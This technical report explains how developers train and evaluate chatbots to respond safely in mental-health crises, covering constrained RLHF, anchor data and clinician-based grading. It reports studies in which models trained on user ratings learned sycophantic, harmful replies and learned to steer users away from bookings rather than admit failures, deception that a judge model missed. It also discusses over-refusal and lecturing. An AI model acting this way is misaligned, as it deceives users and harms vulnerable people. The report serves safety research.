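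The version focused on the worst 10% had a lower cost in the tail than Safe RLHF, but a higher average cost and lower helpfulness scores. When GPT-4o-mini compared the two methods' replies to HarmBench's adversarial prompts, this version won 28.6% of the comparisons and lost 24.9%, with ties on the rest. That difference is well within the variation between runs. A gentler weighting, proportional to $q^2$, had a clearer advantage, with 30.4% wins and 20.7% losses.

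### Stating a confidence level

A training method can also provide a guarantee that its result is very likely to meet a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, HC-RLHF. HC-RLHF uses the Seldonian framework, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019 for algorithms that must meet a stated condition with at least a chosen probability.

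HC-RLHF first sets aside some of the prompts. It trains a candidate on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which applies to the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It then runs the candidate on the $m$ held-out prompts and computes an upper bound on the average cost:

$$\bar{c} + t\,\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the held-out costs, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution at the chosen confidence level. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and a company might then keep its old model.

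The guarantee applies to the average cost, so it doesn't prevent safety compensation. In one experiment, Chittepu and colleagues held out 4,000 prompts. At the earlier crisis rate, a sample of that size would contain about four crises. If the model failed in all four, the earlier costs would give an average of −0.98 and an upper bound of about −0.97 at 90% confidence, so the model would easily pass a limit of 0.

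Using only crisis prompts solves that problem but exposes a weakness in the t-test. If failures score +20 and other replies score −1, limiting the average score to −0.58 allows at most 2% of crisis replies to fail. A model that fails 2.1% of the time is over the limit, so at 95% confidence it should pass the test no more than 5% of the time. But in a test on 100 crisis prompts, it has a 12% chance of showing no failures, in which case the standard deviation is zero, the bound is −1, and the model passes.

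The t-test is unreliable here because it assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor assumption when failures are rare and the sample is small. Chittepu and colleagues also offer a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which only requires knowing the range of costs, but it needs a lot of data. If 1% of test replies failed, the company would need about 15,000 crisis prompts to show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate was at most 2%.

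What the limit means also depends on the cost model. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with safety labels, which make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe replies. HC-RLHF and RAD train theirs on comparisons alone, so a precise bound on their cost may be a poor guide to how many replies are harmful.

In 30 repeated trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. Chittepu and colleagues had allowed a 10% chance of failure, and a method that failed that often would get through 30 trials without a failure only about 4% of the time. The result supports the guarantee, but every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would reject a bad one. In another experiment, the researchers ran HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF once at each of five limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.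 The guarantee assumes that the mix of prompts users send stays the same after deployment.

### A separate limit for each training example

Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed list of examples, so a company can attach a limit to each one. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) give each example its own multiplier, which rises while the model violates that example's limit and falls once the model meets it. A limit on the average has only one multiplier, which can push easy examples further than necessary while hard ones still fail.

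The safety experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that followed instructions but didn't reliably refuse harmful ones. Training kept the model close to its starting point on ordinary requests, as measured by KL divergence. The probability of a refusal had to stay above a set minimum for every harmful request and below a set maximum for every ordinary one. The table gives results on test data, with lower numbers better in both columns.

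| How training enforced the limits | Constraint score in the worst 5% | KL on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed penalty | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| One limit on the average | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| A limit on each example | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Separate limits reduced the worst violations and changed the model's ordinary behaviour least. The model refused every harmful request in a held-out set, while its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, fell by 5%. Win rates fell by 9% for models trained with average limits or the competing methods to reach the same refusal rate. A cost model that hadn't guided the training rated 96% of the new model's replies harmless. This is better evidence than RePO's similar score, which came from the cost model it trained on.

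Hounie and colleagues also tested whether tightening the average limit or raising the fixed penalty would achieve the same result. In a task that ranked search passages, both changes improved typical examples but barely reduced the largest violations.

Another of their experiments offers a better template for crisis conversations, where a good reply isn't a refusal. The experiment, which concerned when a model should use software tools, set a floor on the length-adjusted probability of the right response to each query and a ceiling on that of each of three wrong ones. For the man and his newsreaders, a company could set a floor for a protective reply written by a clinician and a ceiling for the agreeable one. The floor would tend to preserve the clinician's wording, so it would be better to use several good replies than one.

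These limits apply only to the examples in the training set, so a crisis unlike any of them has no limit of its own. Hounie and colleagues found that the improvement carried over to test examples, but they don't prove how far it extends.

### Whether strict limits are practical

Sometimes no model can meet every limit. Peng and colleagues point out that the theory behind Lagrangian training normally requires a policy that stays strictly within the limit, and that such a policy may not exist when the limit applies to every reply. RePO can still run, but $\lambda$ may rise to its cap without removing all the violations. Mistakes in the cost model make this more likely. Suppose the cost model wrongly gives a positive cost to a good reply that asks directly about suicide. Under an average limit, other safe replies can offset the mistake, but RePO penalises the good reply every time the model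 produces it.

Hounie and colleagues handle impossible limits by allowing each one to be loosened, with a penalty. Loosening an example's limit by $u$ adds $p\,u^2$ to the training loss, where $p$ is chosen in advance. At the optimum, $u = \lambda_i/(2p)$, where $\lambda_i$ is that example's multiplier, so limits are loosened most on the examples where they conflict most with the training objective. In an update based on user ratings, those could be the crisis conversations in which users want an unprotective reply.

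The slack also reduced safety substantially. The share of harmless replies fell from 96% to 77% with a $p$ of 20 and to 60% with a $p$ of 10. In return, the KL on ordinary requests fell from 0.2 to 0.12 and 0.09, respectively. A company could allow slack on ordinary limits and none on crisis examples, but only if it had checked the crisis labels carefully.

Strict limits might also make a model refuse too much, since refusing is an easy way to avoid a positive cost. RAD lost helpfulness when it focused on the worst 10%, which is consistent with this. But average limits can also encourage excess caution, because they give credit for making safe replies even safer. RePO, which gives no such credit, raised Alpaca-7B's average helpfulness score by 1.01, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71. However, the reward model that produced these scores had also guided training.

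Peng and colleagues didn't test whether RePO refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. In one of their sample conversations, the RePO model reasonably declined to give a baseball player's home address, but then lectured the user at length on privacy and data protection. Hounie and colleagues address over-refusal more directly by putting a ceiling on refusals.

The hardest practical problem is finding enough bad replies to learn from. If one ordinary conversation in 100,000 contains an unprotective crisis reply, one would appear about every 780 batches of 128 conversations. The worst 0.1% of a batch that size is less than a single reply. The CVaR formula also divides by the size of the tail, so with a 0.1% tail, each reply in the tail gets 1,000 times its normal weight and the training signal becomes very noisy.

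Separate batches of crisis prompts, with costs based on wellbeing labels, make the tail much easier to sample. In a batch of 128 crisis prompts, the worst 10% is about 13 replies. If 1% of crisis replies have a cost of +20 and the rest have a cost of −1, the expected mean cost of that tail is 1.1. But about 28% of these batches would contain no failures, so the company would need to pool several batches before judging whether the model was within its limit.

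## Mixing principle-based preference data into the update

A limit on cost penalises bad replies, but it doesn't show the model what a good one looks like. A company can supply good replies by adding examples to the update's training data that show the behaviour it wants to keep. In a preference update, this anchor data consists of pairs in which a protective reply is preferred to an unprotective one. Clinicians could write every pair by hand, but it is cheaper to write principles and have a language model produce the pairs from them.

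### From a principle to a training pair

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 and called it Constitutional AI. Their constitution was a short list of plain-language principles about what makes a reply harmful.

The researchers first had a model answer prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. They then asked the same model to criticise its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it to remove the fault. After several rounds, they fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. That model gave two new answers to each prompt, and a judge model chose between them according to a stated principle. These choices replaced human judgements about harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgements about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

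The table works through an invented example with the man who has stopped his medication and believes that newsreaders are speaking to him.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Principle | A reply should take the person's fear seriously without confirming a belief that may be delusional. |
| Draft | He is noticing what others miss, and some distance from his sister would be healthy. |
| Critique | The draft treats the belief as fact, ignores the stopped medication, and separates him from someone who could help. |
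| Revision | This sounds frightening, but the presenters aren't addressing him. He should call his prescribing doctor today and ask his sister to stay with him. |
| Choice | Given the principle and both replies, the judge puts a 90% probability on the revision being better. |

In the resulting pair, the revision is the preferred reply and the draft is the rejected one. Bai and colleagues instead paired two fresh answers, but a draft and its revision also make a useful pair because they differ mainly in the fault that the principle describes.

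The judge's probability determines how strongly the pair influences the update. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2, slightly more than the 2 points by which users preferred the agreeable reply in the earlier example. But Bai and colleagues found that a judge that reasoned step by step was nearly always certain, and they got better results by limiting its probabilities to 40–60%. A 60% preference corresponds to a gap of only 0.41, so guarding against an overconfident judge also weakens the pair's influence relative to user ratings.

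In 2024, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI described a related method called rule-based rewards. In one of their experiments, some annotators had favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting that kind of mistake means relabelling the data. Mu and colleagues instead broke the policy into short statements that are true or false of a reply, such as whether it acknowledges the user's feelings or sounds judgemental. A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the method adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the ordinary reward during reinforcement learning. When the policy changes, OpenAI edits the statements.

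Rule-based rewards scored 97.1 on a measure that balances safety against usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. Hotline referrals can follow a simple rule, and OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to refer people with suicidal intent to 988 in the US, Samaritans in the UK and findahelpline.com elsewhere. However, a rule-based reward is one term in a sum, so a large enough reward for user approval can outweigh it.

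### What the companies' principles say about wellbeing

Anthropic has replaced its early list with *Claude's Constitution*, a much longer document of over 35,000 tokens, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, to avoid sycophancy, and not to encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it.

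The document explains its reasons at length because Claude struggled to apply the earlier version's guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from a narrow rule. For example, it thinks a model trained to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when that doesn't help them, might conclude that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the person.

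Anthropic offers this as its current understanding, not as a measured result, but the choice of principle clearly matters for anchor data. In the case of the woman who is thinking about ending her life, a judge that applied the professional-help rule mechanically could choose the curt referral to a crisis line over the warmer reply. Training on thousands of such pairs would push the model toward curt replies.

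OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists the rule headings from its early 2025 version, including one against encouraging self-harm, one on supporting users in mental health discussions, and one against sycophancy. The last two are user-level rules, which explicit instructions can override, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A man who told the model not to contradict him might therefore have weakened the rule that protected him. Becker's Behavioral Health reports in *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* that OpenAI later clarified that its models should avoid affirming delusions, among other protective behaviours.

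Both companies train on these documents, but they describe the process only in outline. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. These are the two main parts of the original method. OpenAI uses different techniques for different behaviours, including deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the written rules before it answers. Many Model Spec examples show a compliant reply beside a violation, much like a preference pair, although OpenAI presents them as aids to interpretation.

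OpenAI also acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and that a model's outputs in training can be right for unintended reasons. Neither company appears to have published how much principle-based data it mixes into an update on user feedback, so the evidence on mixing comes from smaller experiments.

### Anchor data and drift from the reference model

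A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from the reference model, while anchor data trains it to prefer particular replies. If the reference model favours a curt reply where a warm one would be better, the penalty resists a shift to the warm reply. An anchor pair that labels the warm reply as preferred encourages that shift, so anchors can improve on the reference model's behaviour as well as preserve it.

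The distinction disappears if the reference model generates the anchors. Developers rarely release the safety data behind an open model, so *GR-SAP* (2026) substitutes synthetic data. It samples prompts, collects the model's own responses, and mixes these into the fine-tuning data. Training on these responses works like the separate forward KL term described earlier, so it also copies the old model's faults. Critique and revision give the company a chance to remove bad responses before training.

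### What the mixing ratio does to the gradient

Suppose a share $m$ of the training examples are anchors and the rest come from user feedback. The average gradient of the loss is then

$$g = (1-m)\, g_{\text{user}} + m\, g_{\text{anchor}}$$

Each training step moves the model's weights a small distance in the direction opposite to $g$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from users also helps the model fit the anchors. If they conflict, the step improves the fit to the anchors only when their share is large enough. Chen and colleagues derive the condition for a safety gradient added to a task gradient with weight $\rho$. With $\rho = m/(1-m)$, it becomes

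$$\frac{m}{1-m} > -\cos(g_{\text{user}}, g_{\text{anchor}})\, \frac{\|g_{\text{user}}\|}{\|g_{\text{anchor}}\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the gradients are equally long and the cosine is −0.1, anchors must make up more than 9% of the data. At a cosine of −0.5, they must make up more than a third, or more than half if the anchor gradient is half as long as the other.

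The anchor gradient shrinks once the model ranks the anchor pairs correctly by a wide margin, because DPO gives such pairs little weight. The anchors therefore have little effect until the protective behaviour starts to weaken, and some of it can be lost before they counteract the change.

This condition concerns the average over all anchors, which may improve while replies to one kind of conversation get worse. What happens to the man depends on the pairs that concern conversations like his. Let $p$ be the share of those pairs that prefer the protective reply. If only two replies are possible, the DPO optimum is

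$$\frac{\pi(\text{protective})}{\pi(\text{agreeable})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{protective})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{agreeable})} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a modest majority among the pairs has a very large effect. The table is again based on the assumptions that users prefer the agreeable reply 88% of the time and that the reference model gives it 3% of the time. The protective reply is the preferred one in every anchor pair.

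| Anchors as a share of pairs on conversations like his | Chance of the agreeable reply after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | Over 99.9% |
| 25% | 96% |
| 33% | 51% |
| 43% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.3% |

Anchors need to make up about 43% of the pairs on these conversations just to keep the model where it was, but they may be a tiny share of the whole training set. If 100 of 100,000 user-rated pairs involve people in crisis, then adding 100 matched anchor pairs makes anchors half of the crisis pairs and increases the data by only 0.1%. Adding 300,000 general safety pairs instead would make them 75% of the training data, yet they might not include any conversations like the man's. These figures assume that the model treats all crisis pairs as the same kind of prompt. In practice, it might memorise the 100 anchors or learn too little from them about a crisis that looks different.

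Unlike a cost limit, even well-matched anchors don't guarantee a particular failure rate. Suppose the company keeps anchors at 43% of crisis pairs, but in the next update users prefer the agreeable reply 95% of the time instead of 88%. The chance of that reply after training rises from 3% to 14%. With a cost limit, training would increase the penalty on harm in response, but the anchors stay the same until someone measures the result and adds more.

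### Safety data and filters against harmful ratings

Williams and colleagues tested data mixing in the simulations where some or all users rewarded harmful replies. They added public safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF to every round of training. For KTO, they split each comparison into a good example and a bad one. In the therapy environment, this did little to reduce harm, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data.

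The safety data did, however, make the models look safer on public benchmarks. These benchmarks tested whether a model changed its quiz answers to suit the user, whether it gave more praise to a poem or argument that the user liked, and whether it completed sentences in a toxic way. None of them resembles a conversation with someone who wants encouragement to use drugs. A company that relied on the benchmarks would have concluded that the safety data was working.

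Williams and colleagues also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data. GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge in four versions of the filter:

| Version | How the judge decided | What happened to flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | A general question about whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful | Discarded |
| Constitution | The same question, with a constitution-like prompt | Discarded |
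| Five-point | A harm score from 1 to 5, with a cut-off of 2 | Discarded |
| Negative training | The same general question as the normal version | Used as examples of what not to do |

Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and the constitution-like prompt didn't stand out. Using the five-point score together with negative training didn't provide the benefits of both.

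The result in the booking environment was more worrying. Filtering stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the trip. Although the judge had access to the failed booking attempts and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, it still missed much of the steering. Users would also find the steering harder to notice than a false confirmation.

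A better judge might have helped with the bookings, but in the therapy conversations the filter already worked fairly well. The conversations that passed it were much less harmful than the model's average output, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. User ratings were probably highest for the borderline replies closest to what the user wanted, so training kept reinforcing the harmful behaviour.

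Mixing may have failed for at least two reasons. Anchors may be unable to outweigh ratings, or these anchors may have covered the wrong conversations. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF weren't written for these simulated patients, so user feedback was probably almost the only training signal on how to answer them. In the table's terms, safety data made up 75% of the overall mix but may have made up close to none of the contested conversations.

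Negative training came closest to testing matched data, because its bad examples came from the contested conversations. It didn't clearly outperform discarding those examples. But a bad example only discourages one reply, without showing the model a better one. No version gave the model a protective reply to the same patient, so the experiments don't show whether enough good, matched anchors would have worked.

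### Matched data

Good evidence on this comes from a setting without hostile ratings. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 harmless examples in which sharing or keeping data was the right advice, such as retaining research data so that others can reproduce a result. They then asked the models about situations where the same advice would violate someone's privacy, such as an app that holds sensitive user data. Fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

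Mixing in general safety examples did not reliably solve the problem at any of the amounts tested, from 500 to 4,000. But as few as 50 examples of good answers to privacy questions brought the misalignment rate back to roughly its original level on test questions outside those 50.

Bakman and colleagues explain the result from the models' internal activations. The models represented the research and privacy questions similarly, so training on one shifted the answers to the other. When the researchers made the representations less similar during fine-tuning, misalignment fell in most settings. Matched examples presumably help because they train the model to separate the two situations, which a general refusal to help with a crime does not do.

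This supports the view that Williams and colleagues' safety data covered the wrong conversations, but doesn't prove it. Nobody rewarded the models for bad privacy advice, so the 50 examples only had to stop a habit that had spread from elsewhere. Similarly, a model might learn to agree with people about cover letters and then agree with the man about his newsreaders. If the training data includes the man's own thumbs-up, the anchors have to outweigh a direct reward for the wrong reply, and 50 may be far too few.

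Bakman and colleagues also point out that a developer has to know in advance which situations are at risk. Their broader safety tests mostly missed the damage. Companies know that crisis conversations are at risk, but not which kinds of crisis a particular update will affect.

A company can narrow this down by looking for anchors on which the current model fails. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, found that adding random examples from public safety datasets gave inconsistent results and sometimes made a model less safe. They then divided harmful prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered, and paired each prompt with the same refusal. Training on the prompts the model had answered gave better protection on all three models they tested.

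Their method scores each candidate example using the model's internal activations. It averages the activations over a set of refusals and over a set of harmful answers. It then measures how much closer the example's activations are to the refusal average than to the harmful average, once with the dataset's safe reply and once with the model's own reply. The score is the gap between the two measurements, and the examples with the largest gaps go into the training data. When safety examples made up 1% of the data, harmful requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 13.7% of the time with this selection and 59.2% of the time with random selection, averaged over seven fine-tuning tasks.

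The score measures refusal, which is the wrong target for crisis replies. A company could replace the two sets with protective and unprotective crisis replies, but nobody has shown that a model's activations separate those as cleanly. The selection principle is easier to apply to crises. An anchor that repeats what the model already does well adds little, so the company should run the current model on its crisis prompts and draw anchors mainly from the ones it gets wrong.

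### How much safety data is enough

Researchers recommend very different amounts of data, mainly because some examples are much more useful than others. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) reports that its best safety results required at least 60,000 ordinary examples, but only about 13,000 carefully chosen ones, of which 10,000 were explicitly harmful and 3,000 implicitly harmful. Adding explicit examples improved safety on both kinds at first, but eventually helped only with the explicit kind. The man's question about his sister contains nothing explicitly harmful, so training on many refusals of obviously harmful requests would probably do little to help him.

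Too much safety data also makes models less useful. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), excessive amounts made models reject harmless queries. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined refusal training with three different sets of general data and found that, with each set, larger safety gains came with larger losses in general ability.

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) trained models on mixtures of safety data and general preference data, with the general share ranging from 0% to 100%. A larger share of general data made the models easier to attack, regardless of their size, and the paper recommends leaving it out of safety training altogether. A company updating a model on user feedback can't do that, because learning from general data is the purpose of the update.

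These studies mostly measured refusals, so their totals don't show how many crisis pairs to use, but their warning about over-refusal still applies. If every anchor rewards a crisis response, the model may start offering helplines to novelists and grieving relatives. Some anchors should come from ordinary conversations about death, fear or medication, with the crisis script as the rejected reply.

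## How crisis responses are labelled and scored

Choosing the preferred reply in an anchor pair means deciding what counts as protective. Cost models also depend on this decision, as do tests that can block a release. The decision may be based on a clinician's judgement, a written scoring rubric, or the output of a model that imitates clinicians.

### Turning clinical judgement into labels

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to OpenAI's October 2025 update. Some wrote ideal replies, which could serve as anchor data. Others rated the safety of replies from different models.

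Clinicians can also choose the better of two replies. Such comparisons suit reward models and DPO, but they don't record why clinicians disagree. If two of three clinicians prefer a warm reply to a curt one, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.69, whether the third clinician made a mistake or had a considered objection.

A rubric rates each reply or conversation on its own. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source rubric for conversations that may involve suicide risk. It has five dimensions, each with serious and milder faults.

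| Dimension | High potential for harm | Suboptimal, low potential for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting risk | Missing statements that indicate risk | Flagging risk in clearly harmless talk |
| Confirming risk | Not asking when the signs are ambiguous | Repeating rigid safety questions |
| Guiding to human care | Giving no crisis resources | Giving them in an overwhelming form |
| Supportive conversation | Shaming the user, or validating too much | Sounding robotic |
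| Limits of AI | Encouraging reliance on AI over people | Not reminding the user that it is an AI |

The choice of rubric can greatly change a model's score. In the example of the woman thinking about ending her life, the reference model responded protectively 99% of the time if its usual curt referral counts, but only 9% of the time if the response must be the warmer reply that asks whether she is in danger. Under VERA-MH, a model that never went on to ask about her safety would probably get the worst rating for confirming risk.

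VERA-MH automates the rest of the process. One language model plays 100 invented users, 90 of them at some risk of suicide, in conversations of up to 30 turns. Another judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious faults. The first fault it finds in each dimension determines the rating for that dimension, so developers can see what went wrong. Testing one company's model costs about $220.

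### How far clinicians agree

Two graders will sometimes agree by luck. A chance-corrected measure allows for this:

$$\frac{A - A_c}{1 - A_c}$$

Here $A$ is the share of ratings that match and $A_c$ is the share that would match by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each one. Any two of them gave the same rating about 83% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77.

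OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, but this figure isn't corrected for chance. Chance-corrected agreement would be 0.42–0.54 if they considered half the replies desirable, and only 0.09–0.28 if they considered 80% desirable.

Psychiatrists agreed much less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three of them scored 360 replies from four models on eight five-point scales. Real differences between replies, rather than between raters, accounted for 9% to 30% of the variation in scores, depending on the scale. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on replies about ADHD.

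Differences between the studies probably explain much of the gap. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, and answered narrowly worded questions. They trained together and got feedback after every 30 conversations. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists had one 90-minute session and then used broader scales. Their measure also falls when the replies are similar in quality, because there is less real variation to detect.

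The VERA-MH result shows that clinicians can apply the rubric consistently, which is necessary for training a model on their labels, but it doesn't show that other clinicians would accept the rubric. Even among the Spring Health clinicians, 27.5% of disagreements had one clinician choosing the best rating and another the worst.

### A contested reply

The protective reply to the man who believes newsreaders are speaking to him urges him to call his prescribing doctor but doesn't say it comes from an AI.

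The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study used different standards to score whether a reply set appropriate boundaries. Expert A thought a reply did so if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Of the 170 replies that A scored 4 for boundaries, C scored 163 at 2.

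Those scores average 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer with slightly over-directive advice. But the reply to the man has no disclaimer. Neither expert's view matches that description either, so a company that trains on the average adopts a standard that neither expert holds.

Expert C's reason was that a chatbot can't know how isolated a user is or whom else they might consult. That seems especially relevant to the man, who may read special meaning into the chatbot's messages as well as the news. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply may make someone close the chat and not try again. A disclaimer in every message could have that effect.

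VERA-MH takes a middle position by treating a missing reminder as a mild fault. A company could reasonably adopt that rule, but it should recognise that the rule is a choice. Training a cost model on C's labels rather than A's would push the chat model toward frequent disclaimers.

### What the evaluations report

OpenAI published both clinicians' and automated graders' assessments of its October 2025 model. The clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, and the automated graders compared it with the August version of GPT-5. The last column gives the reduction in failures calculated from the automated scores.

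| Type of conversation | Reduction in undesired replies, according to clinicians | Automated score, August to October | Reduction in failures, according to automated graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% to 97% | 94% |

Automated grading showed larger improvements in every category. The different comparison models could explain this. But OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to teach the model and track its performance, so the model may have learned what those guides cover better than it learned what clinicians value.

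A test can also be too narrow. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card (the safety report published with a model) describes a measure called "not_unsafe", which checks that a reply contains nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi sees no improvement in that later model's mental health scores and objects that such tests don't show whether a reply helps or harms the user.

The results from Bentley and colleagues support the objection, because most of the serious failures they found were omissions. Their GPT-4o judge reviewed conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. In half of them, the chatbot failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. Only 2% contained information about possible suicide methods. Depending on the policy, a test for disallowed content could miss many of these omissions.

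Anthropic uses a broader standard for longer conversations. It checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both over-refusing and over-sharing. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers, also recommends measuring both harm and over-refusal.

Changes in grading make Anthropic's scores hard to compare over time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86% on the longer suicide and self-harm conversations in late 2025. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of a later system card, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64% and Claude Mythos Preview 94%. *Section 8* attributes the 30-point improvement to updated graders that check for crisis referrals and for how the model presents its role as an AI. Expert A and Expert C disagreed about the second check, so a company's position on it can affect its published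 scores.

More recent system cards report little overall change. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests that included wellbeing, though its replies were sometimes longer than desirable. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. The safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved its behaviour, so testing the model alone can give a different result from testing the product. VERA-MH tests only the model's text, so it doesn't cover protections such as pop-ups and referral to human staff.

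Independent testers have found that chatbots respond better to explicit statements of risk than to hints. The company mpathic tested models on 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by 50 clinicians. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest overall on suicide risk, while GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. All the chatbots did worse on eating disorders, where warning signs can look like dieting or fitness.

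A model can score well on crisis referrals and still be judged unsuitable for teenagers seeking emotional support. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, credits Claude with giving crisis resources to users who show signs of self-harm. But it advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because Claude can't reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer them to someone else.

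### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Many tests score one reply to one message. Suppose the man with the newsreaders spends an evening complaining about his sister, and each reply sympathises without mentioning his delusion. A grader scoring each reply separately might pass them all. But after thirty replies, he may trust the chatbot more than his sister, and nobody has asked about his medication. Belli and colleagues similarly argue that a reply that is safe once can become harmful if the model keeps giving it while the risk goes unaddressed.

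*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) uses simulated patients to put pressure on a chatbot over many turns. It counts failures such as promising certainty, taking over a professional's role, hinting at an exclusive relationship, and confirming harmful beliefs. It argues that dependence can develop gradually through comfort and empathy, without any single obvious violation.

Longer conversations also give a model more chances to fail. If each of thirty replies independently has a 99% chance of being acceptable, all thirty will be acceptable only 74% of the time. A model can therefore score lower on long conversations even if its replies don't get worse. Anthropic's single-message scores started at 98.6%, and ten independent replies at that rate would all pass 87% of the time, close to Opus 4.5's 86% on longer conversations.

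Researchers have to score replies turn by turn to show that they get worse during a conversation. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, found that the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. For models specialised in medicine, scores fell below 4 by the third turn. These were tests of medical ethics under pressure, so scores may not fall by the same amount in conversations with someone in distress. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested much longer exchanges and found that a safe first reply doesn't reliably predict safe behaviour later.

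OpenAI listed long conversations as a weakness of its safeguards in a post, then estimated in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. In May 2026, it said that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm where the risk became clear over time. This figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a 50% relative improvement could take the rate from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when serious risk emerged from the context.

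A company that wants to train on these problems needs labels for whole conversations, but such a label doesn't show which of thirty replies to change. VERA-MH's question-by-question results show what went wrong, though a developer still has to decide where the model should have acted differently.

### False alarms when crises are rare

The crisis detector described earlier wrongly flagged about 5,000 ordinary conversations to find 87 crises. A more accurate one would still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of crisis conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 98% of the others (its specificity). At the earlier rate of 0.1%, 100,000 conversations contain 100 crises. The detector finds 95 of them but also flags 2% of the other 99,900, or 1,998. The share of its alarms that are correct is

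$$\frac{95}{95 + 1{,}998} \approx 4.5\%$$

For half the alarms to be correct, this detector would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

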